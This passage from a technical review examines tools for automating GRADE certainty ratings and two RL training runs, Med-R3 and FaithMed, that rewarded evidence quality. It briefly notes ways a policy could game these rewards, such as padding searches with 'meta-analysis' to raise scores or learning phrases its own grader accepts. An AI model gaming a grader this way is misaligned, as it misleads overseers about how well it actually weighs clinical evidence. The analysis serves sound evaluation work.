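Imprecision comes closest to plain arithmetic. GRADE defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range, as Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues explain in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. A program can convert a risk ratio into a change in absolute risk and check whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold:

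change in risk = baseline risk × (risk ratio − 1)

In Cochrane's probiotics table, the baseline risk of diarrhoea for children under five is 22.3% and the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.55, so probiotics prevent between 10.0 and 15.8 cases per hundred children. If the smallest worthwhile benefit is 5 fewer cases per hundred, the whole interval is above that threshold and there is no reason to rate down for imprecision. If it is 12 fewer cases, the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold and the evidence is imprecise.

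Baseline risk matters as much as the threshold. For children whose risk is only 5%, the same risk ratios mean 2.3 to 3.6 fewer cases per hundred, so the whole interval is below the 5-case threshold. The estimate is still precise, but it suggests the benefit is too small to matter. A program can do these calculations instantly, but the threshold depends on how much diarrhoea is worth preventing, which the trial data don't determine.

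For inconsistency, programs can compute I², which estimates how much of the variation between trial results goes beyond chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of trials, and Q is the sum of the squared distances between each trial's result and the pooled result, weighted by the trial's precision. Negative values of I² are set to zero. Suppose two trials find risk ratios of 0.60 and 0.75. I² is about 94% if both trials are large, with confidence intervals of 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.69 to 0.81, but about 10% if both are small, with intervals of 0.45 to 0.81 and 0.56 to 1.01. A rule based on I² alone would penalise the large trials, even though both show a clear benefit and the small ones leave more doubt.

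Review teams also set different cut-offs for I². *Effectiveness and safety of self-management interventions for improving glycemic control*, a review of diabetes programmes in sub-Saharan Africa, lowered certainty by one level when I² was above 50% and by two when it was 90% or more. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility*, a review of jump training in female athletes, treated anything above 25% as a possible problem and used I² only as supporting evidence. At an I² of 40%, the sports team might lower the rating but the diabetes team would not.

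A program can also combine risk-of-bias ratings across trials, but a person must choose the rule. The diabetes team lowered the certainty rating by one level if more than half of the studies had one of three listed flaws. Under that rule, two small flawed trials would lower the rating even if a third, sound trial supplied 90% of the weight in the pooled estimate. Counting trials by weight would avoid this, but a person would still have to set the threshold for how much weight can come from flawed trials.

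Publication bias is harder to rate because the studies that would reveal it are unpublished. The sports team used Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically different results from large ones. The test has little power when there are few studies, and small studies can differ for reasons other than publication bias, such as enrolling sicker patients.

Indirectness has no equivalent statistic, so an appraiser has to judge whether the differences between the trials and the question would change the effect. A language model can easily detect that the trials enrolled 50-year-olds and the question concerns 80-year-olds, but whether the age difference matters depends on the drug and the disease. The diabetes team expected no indirectness because its inclusion criteria were so specific, but a doctor who used the same studies to answer a question about patients in another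 region would have to judge indirectness again.

In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, lists some of the choices his group has found a reviewer must make before software can rate certainty. These include the question itself, the source of the baseline risk, the threshold for each outcome, the statistical model for pooling, the point at which trials at high risk of bias dominate the evidence, and any subgroups that might explain inconsistent results. Software can apply these choices consistently, but two teams that choose differently will get different ratings from the same software.

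### EvidenceGRADEr and the dataset of Cochrane ratings

Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, avoided setting thresholds by training a system, EvidenceGRADEr, to imitate published ratings, much as Marshall and colleagues had done with RobotReviewer. The ratings came from a June 2020 copy of Cochrane's database, which contained 8,034 reviews. Software took each certainty level from the summary-of-findings tables and searched the footnotes for the reasons, using a list of equivalent terms (for example, "heterogeneity" counted as inconsistency). The researchers dropped cases in which the extracted reasons didn't add up to the published level.

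This left 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 reviews. Only 14% had high certainty, while 54% had low or very low certainty. When the researchers checked their extraction against another team's manual work on 103 reviews, the extraction was correct for 93% of the certainty levels and 96% of the reasons. The labels are therefore a fairly accurate record of what Cochrane's authors decided, including any mistakes they made.

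EvidenceGRADEr took three kinds of input:

- Numbers, such as the count of studies and participants, the relative effect and the limits of its confidence interval.
- Categories, such as the medical area and the type of effect measure.
- Text, namely the outcome, the review's abstract, its plain-language summary and its authors' conclusions.

A small neural network processed the numbers, and SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers, processed the text. A final layer combined their outputs into a prediction. The researchers tested the system on each tenth of the data in turn, and kept all outcomes from the same review together so that the system couldn't learn from a near-duplicate of a test case.

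The table shows how well it predicted each reason for rating down. The F1 scores are for detecting that reason, and the second column gives the score from predicting it for every body of evidence. The first two columns can be calculated from the published counts.

| Reason for rating down | Share of evidence affected | F1 if always flagged | F1 without text | F1 with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
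| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Šuster and colleagues conclude that judgments of risk of bias and imprecision can be automated with reasonable accuracy, but the scores for these two look high mainly because the problems are common. For risk of bias, the system found 92% of the cases in which Cochrane had rated down, but only 68% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that it flagged about 80% of all the evidence and correctly left unflagged only about 37% of the cases without the problem, which gives a κ of roughly 0.3.

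The system did poorly on inconsistency because its inputs included neither I² nor the results of individual trials, so it had to infer inconsistency from indirect signs such as the number of studies. Inconsistency is one of the easier reasons for downgrading to compute, and a one-line formula with the right data would probably have done better.

The system's improvement on indirectness and publication bias came largely from the text. But Cochrane authors write their abstracts and conclusions after rating the evidence, and often mention the rating there, so the system can pick it up from a phrase like "low-certainty evidence suggests" without appraising the evidence. When the researchers removed one input at a time, leaving out the abstracts or conclusions was among the changes that most worsened predictions of the overall certainty level.

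In predicting the overall level of certainty, EvidenceGRADEr had an average F1 of 0.49 across the four levels, compared with 0.13 for always answering "low". Its predictions differed from Cochrane's ratings by 0.77 levels on average, compared with 0.80 for always answering "low". Šuster and colleagues point out that the average error was within one level, but always answering "low" also meets that standard. A version that predicted the level as a number reduced the error to 0.62 but was worse at identifying high and very low certainty.

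Merging the levels into two classes, high or moderate and low or very low, raised the average F1 to 0.74. A simpler statistical model that used no text scored 0.63 on the same task. The 0.63 may be a better guide to performance on a medical question that no review has answered, because there would be no conclusions for the system to use. A neural model without text might have done somewhat better, but the system would still need pooled results, which someone would have to produce first.

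### Fixed rules: URSE and network meta-analysis

Other developers have written GRADE's steps out as rules. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, an open-source program that applies an adapted version of GRADE to meta-analyses of randomised trials. On 115 Cochrane reviews, URSE gave the same certainty level as the human authors 63.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.44.

| Item in URSE | Accuracy | F1 |
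|---|---|---|
| Number of participants (for imprecision) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| I² (for inconsistency) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quality of the review's own methods | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These items are easier than the GRADE judgements they stand for. A participant count doesn't show where the confidence interval lies relative to an important effect. The last item, which uses the AMSTAR checklist, concerns how well the reviewers conducted the review, which isn't one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty. The reported scores don't include indirectness or publication bias.

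The four accuracies multiply to about 0.62, which is almost exactly the agreement on the final level. We would expect this if the errors were independent and any single error produced a wrong level. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that risk of bias, by far the least accurate item, causes most of the wrong levels. The paper concludes that full automation isn't appropriate, because GRADE depends on judgement and on the context in which the evidence arose.

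Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) reported much higher agreement in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*. They studied two network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once by combining trials that tested different pairs. Such a project can require hundreds of certainty ratings, so automation could save much work. They wrote decision rules for three of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty (risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency) and applied them to 374 direct comparisons between treatments.

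The reviewers' consensus matched the automated rating for all 292 comparisons with only one study. For the other 82, it matched 96% of the time on the overall rating and 99% to 100% of the time on each separate reason. The reviewers therefore changed about three of the 374 overall ratings.

Before the rules were applied, people had already rated each study's risk of bias, and two reviewers had independently rated its indirectness and settled their differences. Inconsistency can't arise with a single study, so the program did little except carry those ratings forward. The reviewers also saw each suggested rating before they confirmed it, which may have made them less likely to disagree, as probably happened with RobotReviewer. The result is good evidence that rules can handle the routine steps once people have made the difficult judgements, but it doesn't show that a program could make those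 judgements from the trial reports.

### General language models

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote the most direct survey of the field, *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment*. They searched ten databases up to February 2025, screened 3,719 records and included 20 studies, nine of them on RobotReviewer. The review covers ChatGPT and Claude 2 only as tools for appraising single studies or checking how reviews were reported and conducted.

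The review lists three tools for assessing certainty: EvidenceGRADEr; GRADEpro, the standard software for building summary-of-findings tables; and a 2015 system that graded the strength of medical recommendations from abstracts. According to Šuster and colleagues, the 2015 system reached 64% accuracy at best on three grades, while agreement among the human annotators was only about κ = 0.5.

The survey may have missed relevant work because it excluded conference abstracts, material without peer review, and 44 studies that presented an algorithm without a usable tool. Its search also ended two months before the URSE paper came out. Still, no published study seems to have given a general language model the trials behind a large set of Cochrane outcomes and scored the model's full GRADE ratings against the published ones.

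Some newer studies test parts of the task. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) examined whether models encode how well supported a medical claim is. The study tested 22 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on 20,611 claims, which were drawn from three grading frameworks and had four-level evidence grades. When asked to state the grade, the models did no better than chance.

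The study also trained a simple linear estimator to predict the grade from the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The estimator had a median AUROC of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The activations therefore contained some information about evidence strength that the models' answers didn't reflect. Larger models were no better in this respect, and reasoning models were the worst. The wording of the claims also partly predicted the grade, so the estimator may have relied somewhat on how people phrase well-supported statements, although the study included controls for this.

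This test measures whether models can recognise that a claim is well supported, which is different from appraising the trials behind it. It didn't cover the largest commercial models. Still, the results give clear reason to be wary of the simplest kind of certainty grader, an open model that reads an answer and states how good the evidence is.

Supplying the evidence seems to help models judge its quality. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested models on questions drawn from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines, and describe a "moderate ability" to reason about evidence quality when the models received contextual information. Each doubling of a review's citations was associated with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer. At that rate, a model that was right half the time on reviews with 10 citations would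 be right about 69% of the time on reviews with 80. This is plausibly because models remember the famous reviews. If so, a test on well-known Cochrane reviews would overstate how well a model can appraise evidence on obscure questions, where an automated rating would be most useful.

Results on related tasks suggest which parts of GRADE language models might handle well. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer a yes-or-no checklist about the methods of systematic reviews, and it reached a mean κ of 0.90. When they repeated the assessment 60 times, 18 of the 27 items always got the same answers. But *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* found that five older models working alone did worse than people, and did worst on PRECIS-2, a tool for rating how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. That rating is similar to judging indirectness,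 so the result fits the view that indirectness will be among the last parts of GRADE to be automated well.

Developers have built GRADE into larger systems, some much more faithfully than others. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a pipeline for drafting clinical guidelines that follows the proper sequence. It groups results by comparison and outcome, computes a pooled estimate, appraises each study with a tool suited to its design, and applies GRADE's rules for rating up and down. After that, a simulated panel whose members all run on GPT-4.1 drafts recommendations.

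The prompt in *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for research on brain imaging in psychiatry, gives a model a structured summary of one study and asks it to rate inconsistency, publication bias and overall certainty. GRADE doesn't allow this shortcut. Inconsistency means differences in results between studies, so it can't be judged from one study, and a single report contains little sign of which other studies went unpublished. The model will still fill in the fields because the prompt requires an answer for each.

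*GAPS* (2025), a medical question-answering benchmark, comes closer to using GRADE to score answers. An automated agent writes the scoring rubrics, looking first for guidelines, then for systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies. The paper calls this order the GRADE hierarchy, but GRADE has no level for guidelines, which can make firm recommendations on weak evidence. A rubric that credits an answer for following a guideline could therefore reward more confidence than the evidence supports. The agent also considers risk of bias, consistency and directness, which should reduce this problem if it assesses them well.

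Automated grades are also available to doctors. OpenEvidence, whose software answers clinical questions for US physicians, has a feature called EvidenceGrade that adapts GRADE to give ratings at the point of care, according to the trade site HIT Consultant. It also covers questions that have no official guideline. Published ratings are least likely to exist for these questions, so users will often have nothing to check the grade against.

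Nobody seems to have compared a rule-based tool with a general language model on the same bodies of evidence, so there is no good basis for preferring one. Harasgama and colleagues (2026) surveyed automation for evidence synthesis more broadly and found few studies that compared different approaches to the same stage of the work.

### GRADErater and official positions

The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building its own tool. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe the tool, GRADErater (GRADE Rating Automation Through Enhanced Reasoning), in *AI-enabled GRADE*. The project group set seven principles for it: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement.

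The group used official GRADE sources to write decision rules for each GRADE domain, covering both meta-analyses of two treatments and network meta-analyses. GRADE experts validated the rules, and the group built a first version of the tool on them. The group plans to add features based on generative AI, versions in other languages and integration with GRADEpro. The programme of Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* lists the launch of the prototype alongside GRADEbot, a separate assistant for people using GRADE.

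Starting with rules is sensible because reviewers can inspect a rule and change its threshold if they disagree, which is much harder with a neural network such as EvidenceGRADEr. Rules also give the same rating for the same inputs, whereas language models often change their risk-of-bias ratings between runs.

Validation of GRADErater is at an early stage. Experts have confirmed that its rules follow GRADE guidance, but the project group was still evaluating the rules and the interface when it published its article. The group plans to revise the tool, present it to the GRADE Working Group and then seek formal approval. No published study seems to have compared GRADErater's ratings with those of reviewers who hadn't seen its output. Even perfect compliance with GRADE wouldn't solve the problem that GRADE levels assigned by human reviewers poorly predicted which estimates would last.

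Guyatt's group is also developing an instrument, for reviews that compare two interventions. Guyatt writes that no existing AI tool for evidence synthesis is trustworthy, affordable and user-friendly enough for widespread use. The group takes a similar view of the human role and wants its software to justify every key decision so that someone with a deep understanding of GRADE can check it. Guyatt considers moving from a certainty rating to a recommendation well beyond current AI, because that step also involves patients' values, costs and fairness.

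Cochrane allows review authors to use AI under conditions set out in a 2025 joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also produce or support systematic reviews. Authors remain responsible for the review, must keep human oversight, and should be able to show that the AI doesn't undermine the review's rigour. They must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, which would include a proposed risk-of-bias rating or GRADE level even if a person later approved it.

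## Two medical training runs that rewarded evidence quality: Med-R3 and FaithMed

Med-R3 and FaithMed each trained medical language models with a reward that depended partly on evidence. Med-R3's reward rose when the model retrieved documents of a more trusted type, such as systematic reviews. FaithMed's rose when the model's reasoning met a checklist of good practice in finding and using evidence. Neither run used a risk-of-bias rating or a GRADE level. Both produced models that answered more medical questions correctly, but neither team tested whether the models stated the right degree of certainty.

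### How GRPO works

Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its score is from the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the policy more likely to write the right answers and less likely to write the wrong ones. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises the policy for moving far from a fixed reference model.

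Only differences within a group affect training. If all four answers cite equally weak trials, a score for evidence quality has no effect. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a small difference can count as much as a large one. If all four answers are right and two earn an extra 0.01 for better evidence, the advantages are again +1 and −1. A minor part of the reward can therefore determine what the policy learns from questions it already answers correctly.

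### Med-R3's reward for study design

In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to search a medical library while they reasoned. The team, from Peking University and the company Baichuan, used 10,521 questions, nearly all from medical exams. The library contained 600,000 research papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries, 10,000 documents from medical books and 10,000 clinical guidelines. Each search returned five documents.

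Training had three stages of 41 steps each. Stage 1 rewarded right answers, reasoning that resembled a stronger model's worked solutions, and searching at least three times. Stage 2 rewarded right answers, the quality of the retrieved documents, and how much of the reasoning drew on them. Stage 3 rewarded only right answers in the correct format. The evidence-quality reward was active for a third of the training.

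To calculate this reward, the team had DeepSeek-V3 assign each retrieved document an evidence level e:

| Level e | Type of document | Points (7 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review or meta-analysis | 6 |
| 2 | Randomised trial | 5 |
| 3 | Cohort study | 4 |
| 4 | Case-control study | 3 |
| 5 | Case series or case report | 2 |
| 6 | Background information or expert opinion | 1 |

The reward is the average number of points over the D documents that the policy retrieved for an answer:

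R_quality = (1/D) × Σ (7 − e)

The training program then normalises this number and adds it to the other parts of the reward.

Suppose one answer draws on five randomised trials, all of which lost half their patients and let recruiters foresee who would get the drug. Each trial earns 5 points, so the average is 5.0. Another answer draws on one systematic review, which earns 6 points, and four well-conducted cohort studies, which earn 4 each. Its average is (6 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 4.4, so the answer with the badly biased trials gets the higher reward.

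If normalisation maps the range from 1 to 6 onto 0 to 1, the two averages become 0.80 and 0.68. This gap of 0.12 is small compared with the gap between a right and a wrong answer, so giving up a right answer for better-looking evidence would rarely increase the total reward. But when every answer in a group is right and the other parts of the reward are equal, GRPO rescales the gap so that it affects training about as much as a gap between right and wrong answers would.

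The biased trials get a higher reward because the label records study design, not risk of bias. DeepSeek-V3 has to name one of the six types and add nothing else, and its instructions don't mention concealment, blinding or missing patients. In GRADE terms, the label roughly matches the starting level of certainty, before any of the five reasons for rating down is applied.

A systematic review earns the full 6 points even if its authors have little confidence in its findings. For example, the Cochrane review of exercise for depression would earn all 6, although it rated the evidence for one of its main comparisons as low certainty. The reward would be the same whether the policy then wrote that exercise "may help" or that it "helps".

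Med-R3's reward has no separate level for clinical guidelines, so DeepSeek-V3 would probably have to label many of them as background information, worth a single point. A policy that found a good guideline could therefore score lower than one that found a case report.

The best type of study also depends on the question. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the model had to say which cancer a construction worker is most at risk of, given that he smokes, works with insulation and has become breathless. The trained model found a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which workers exposed to asbestos died of lung cancer at 2.8 times the expected rate, and it answered correctly. A randomised trial of asbestos exposure would be unethical, so the lack of trials isn't a weakness in the evidence for this question. Yet a single cohort study of asbestos workers would earn fewer points than an irrelevant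 randomised trial of a lung cancer treatment.

The policy can raise its quality score by changing its search terms. Adding "meta-analysis" or "randomised trial" to a query would probably bring up higher-level documents. This is useful as long as the documents remain relevant, but the quality score doesn't measure relevance. The rewards for right answers and for using the retrieved material provide some protection, because irrelevant documents are unlikely to increase either reward.

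### Whether the evidence reward helped

Lu and colleagues tested each part of the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, without it. The model averaged 56.03% across nine test scores with the full reward and 54.20% without the evidence-quality term. Removing other parts of the reasoning and retrieval rewards, one at a time, lowered the average by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, so evidence quality was about as useful as the other parts.

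All nine scores were higher with the term, by 0.3 to 3.8 points. The average gain was 1.4 points on question types used in training and 2.4 points on other types. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but all nine comparisons involve the same two trained models. Lu and colleagues report no repeat runs or confidence intervals, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

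They also don't report whether the policy retrieved higher-level documents after training. This matters because 43% of the documents in the library were Wikipedia entries, which would normally earn one point. A policy could raise its reward considerably by retrieving research papers of any kind instead of Wikipedia entries. The extra accuracy might come mostly from that change rather than from preferring trials to cohort studies. Training another model with a simple bonus for research papers would help separate these explanations.

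The reward depends on what the policy retrieves, even if the policy then ignores the best document. Two doctors examined 300 questions that a larger Med-R3 model had answered wrongly, and attributed 14% of the errors to ignoring high-quality evidence. In one case, the question was which drug for type 2 diabetes is most likely to cause low blood sugar. The model overlooked a large randomised trial that pointed to glimepiride, and relied instead on an observational study that pointed to rosiglitazone. If the policy had retrieved both studies during training, the trial would have raised the policy's quality score even though the answer didn't draw on it.

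Another 33% of the errors came from misreading suitable documents, often by treating a correlation as a cause. Better document labels wouldn't prevent these errors, because they arise after retrieval.

### FaithMed's checklists

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored what the model being trained wrote about its evidence. They worked with clinicians to write checklists for five steps of evidence-based practice: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. They then trained two small open models, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, to search for information in several rounds and cite the passages they used.

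The team began with 26 checklist items and reduced them to 15 by testing them on 300 worked solutions from a stronger model. Software merged items that gave nearly the same results and rewrote those that rarely applied. It removed any item that the solutions met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A medical expert then edited the final list, which has three items for each step.

The removal rule makes sense for GRPO, which can't learn from an item that every answer passes or every answer fails. But it also limits the checklist to things the stronger model already did some of the time. If the clinicians had included an item on whether a cited trial concealed its allocation, the rule would probably have removed it, because models rarely discuss this when answering exam questions.

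Zhang and colleagues define the Appraise step as checking whether the policy has "critically assessed" the retrieved evidence "for relevance and support". Its three items are:

| Appraise item | What the policy must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Evidence-faithful synthesis | Make only claims that the cited passages support, without unexplained leaps |
| Evidence conflict recognition | State openly when retrieved passages disagree |
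| Evidence sufficiency judgment | Admit when the passages don't address what it searched for |

To pass the item on faithful synthesis, claims must "accurately reflect the content of those passages, with the correct logical direction". This standard is worthwhile because a model that misreports even good sources is dangerous. But a model can pass by accurately summarising a badly biased trial, and nothing on the checklist requires it to consider how researchers conducted the trial.

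This is a narrower meaning of "appraise" than the usual one in evidence-based medicine. *Med-R²* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the Med-R3 team, describes appraisal as grading trials by how likely their methods and results are to be free from bias. FaithMed's example of good appraisal concerns a patient with movement problems and rings around the corneas. The trained model chose a passage linking these rings to copper deposits over passages that only listed possible diagnoses. It judged which passage answered the question and did not assess the quality of the research.

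Some other items come closer to GRADE. Under Apply, the policy can earn credit for checking whether a passage concerns patients like the one in the question, which resembles GRADE's judgement of indirectness. It can also earn credit for giving more weight to authoritative sources, for example by favouring official vaccination guidance over a general background article. The item on conflicting passages overlaps a little with inconsistency, although its example involves conflicting recommendations rather than conflicting trial results. No item covers risk of bias, imprecision or publication bias.

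### How FaithMed scores each step

Each answer consists of steps, and each step ends in either a search or a final answer. The checklist items that apply depend on the step: Ask applies to the first step, Acquire to any search, Assess to the final answer, and Appraise and Apply to any step that follows a successful search. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, marks each applicable item as met or unmet. The checklist score is a process reward because it is based on individual steps.

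The algorithm compares each step's marks with those of similar steps, such as other steps that followed the retrieval of nearly the same passages. This gives the step its own advantage, which training adds to the advantage of the whole answer with a weight of 0.05:

total advantage = answer's advantage + 0.05 × step's checklist advantage

Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one of its steps scores two standard deviations above similar steps for its handling of evidence, the total for that step is −1 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.9. Training still discourages the step, only slightly less than it would without the evidence score.

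The checklist matters more when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the advantage from answer correctness is then zero and the policy can learn only from the checklist. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight, so if the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers will be right in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸).

FaithMed multiplies by the weight of 0.05 after dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight still applies even in these groups. Med-R3 includes the evidence score in the reward before that division, so the score can have its full effect when answers are otherwise equal. A faulty evidence grader therefore has less influence over any single update in FaithMed than in Med-R3.

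### FaithMed's results

The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions. For the last two columns, the researchers first trained the models on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Reward in training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after worked examples | 4B, after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
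| Right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Right answers and checklist, scored over the whole answer | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Right answers and checklist, scored step by step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without worked examples, adding the step-by-step checklist raised accuracy from 41.0% to 47.8% for the smaller model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for the larger one. These gains average about 5.8 percentage points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The introduction's figure of 10.8% doesn't match the published scores.

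When the models had already learned from worked examples, the checklist added only 1.1 and 2.1 points. Part of the larger gain therefore probably came from learning to search and reason in steps, which examples can also teach. Still, both model sizes reached their highest accuracy with the step-by-step checklist and no worked examples, so the checklist was at least a good substitute for them.

Scoring whole answers with the same checklist barely helped, and after worked examples it made accuracy slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that whole-answer scoring can reward or penalise an early search for something the policy wrote much later. This is plausible, and it means the gain depended heavily on how training assigned credit to steps. The study didn't test a checklist unrelated to evidence, such as one for clear writing, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding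 good use of evidence.

The 4B model's gains were also uneven. More than half of its average gain came from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. These calculations require choosing the right formula and putting in the right numbers, which has little to do with the quality of clinical evidence. On the other six sets, the model gained 2.5 points on average, and it did worse on one of them.

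The 1.7B model met 44.9% of Appraise items, up from 23.5%, and the 4B model met 48.5%, up from 26.1%. With whole-answer scoring, they met 34.3% and 36.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't report these scores for the models they rewarded only for right answers, so it isn't clear how much that training would have raised them.

They also retrained the 1.7B model five times, each time leaving out the reward for one step. Without the Appraise reward, its Appraise score was 9.35 points lower, at about 35.6%. That is still 12 points above the untrained model, so more than half of the improvement came from the rest of the training. Leaving out the reward for searching lowered the Appraise score by 5.9 points, presumably because a poor search leaves less to appraise.

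This experiment shows that the Appraise reward changed what the policy wrote. But the results cover only checklist scores, so they don't show whether the reward made the answers more accurate. Med-R3's ablation is more informative on this point because it compared accuracy with and without the evidence-quality term.

### Checks on the graders

Lu and colleagues compared their evidence grader with people, and Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with another language model. The number of gradings in the last row is calculated from the published training settings.

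| | Med-R3 | FaithMed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grader | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
| What it judges | Type of document | Whether a step meets the checklist |
| Comparison | Two clinical researchers' agreed labels for 150 documents | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Agreement | Weighted κ of 0.74 | κ of 0.58 on Appraise, 0.52 on average |
| Gradings in training | About 4 million retrieved documents for one model | At least 76,800 steps for one model |

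A weighted κ of 0.74 is much higher than most models have reached on overall RoB 2 ratings. Identifying a study's type is easier than judging its risk of bias, because papers usually state their design. When DeepSeek-V3 placed a document in one of the top two levels, it was right at least 89% of the time. The check supports using DeepSeek-V3 to identify study types, but it can't show that the reward favours trustworthy studies, because the human researchers it was compared with were also labelling study type.

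DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether answers were correct, both during training and in the final tests. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such a model can pass on its biases. They checked these judgements more thoroughly than its other work. On a sample of answers, human experts agreed with about 97% of its judgements, compared with about 60% for an exact-match program. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the final tests instead, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 56.0% to 55.1%, and Med-R3 was still well ahead of the other training methods.

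FaithMed's check of its labels is weaker. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labels are robust because the two Gemini models agreed on 80% of them, but κ between the models was only 0.41 on the Acquire items and 0.45 on the Assess items. Both models come from Google and could share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a doctor would agree with either. Clinicians helped design the checklist, but the paper reports no comparison between the grader's marks and clinicians' marks.

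The grader used in training also appears to have produced the reported checklist scores. In the paper's comparison of graders, the scores from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite match those reported for the trained 4B model on all five steps, allowing for rounding. Because the policy was trained to score well with this grader, some of its improvement could come from using phrases that the grader tends to accept. Gemini-3-Flash gave a similar Appraise score (44%, compared with 48% from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite), which is mildly reassuring. But the paper has no Gemini-3-Flash scores for the untrained model, so the size of the improvement remains unconfirmed.

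A developer can reduce this problem by using different models for training and evaluation. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), which describes another medical training run, kept its evaluation judge separate from the reward model. This makes it harder for a policy to score well just by learning one grader's preferences, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both models share.

The graders in both runs also worked from short texts. Lu and colleagues split documents into pieces of no more than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average research paper in their library was nearly four times as long. Zhang and colleagues used short snippets. A piece from a discussion section may omit how many patients dropped out or who knew which treatment each patient received. Even a perfect appraiser couldn't have rated risk of bias reliably from this material, so a training run that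 rewarded such ratings would need to retrieve full trial reports and preferably their protocols.

### Right answers and stated certainty

Both teams measured success mostly on questions with a known answer. Before training, Lu and colleagues removed questions without a single best answer, including those whose answer was a range or a vague value. This makes answers easier to grade, but it also removes many questions on which the evidence is unsettled, where a doctor would most need to know how certain an answer is.

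As in the probiotics example, an answer of "yes" can earn full marks whether the evidence supports "probably" or only "may". Higher accuracy on exam questions therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to distinguish the two, even if its training rewarded it for finding systematic reviews.

HealthBench, one of the tests for Med-R3, uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of exam questions, and doctors wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. The evidence-quality term raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on it from 37.7 to 41.0, one of the larger gains. Lu and colleagues report only the overall score, so the improvement could reflect greater accuracy, fuller advice or more careful wording.

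FaithMed rewarded expressions of uncertainty directly through an item called "uncertainty calibration" in the Assess step. The policy passes this item if it includes at least one clear hedge when the evidence is weak. In the paper's examples, "weak" mainly means that the retrieved passages didn't address the question. A policy that found a relevant but badly biased trial could therefore pass other items on its use of evidence without needing to hedge.

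The item also has no scale to distinguish "probably" from "may", and the grader has no independent certainty rating to compare with the answer. Under the instructions, the item is unmet if the answer expresses no uncertainty, so the grader might penalise a confident answer with strong support. Calibration normally means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right or how strong its evidence is, and FaithMed didn't measure either match. The 4B model's score for the whole Assess step rose from 9.0% to 19.1%, so it still failed most of these items after training.

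A more direct test would take questions from recent Cochrane reviews and compare the wording of each answer with the published GRADE level. The developers would have to keep those reviews out of training, and the set would have to include evidence rated low and very low certainty. Neither team reports such a test.

### Other training runs

No other published training run seems to have rewarded a model for evidence level, risk of bias or GRADE certainty. Some projects have similar names or use evidence quality somewhere other than in the reward.

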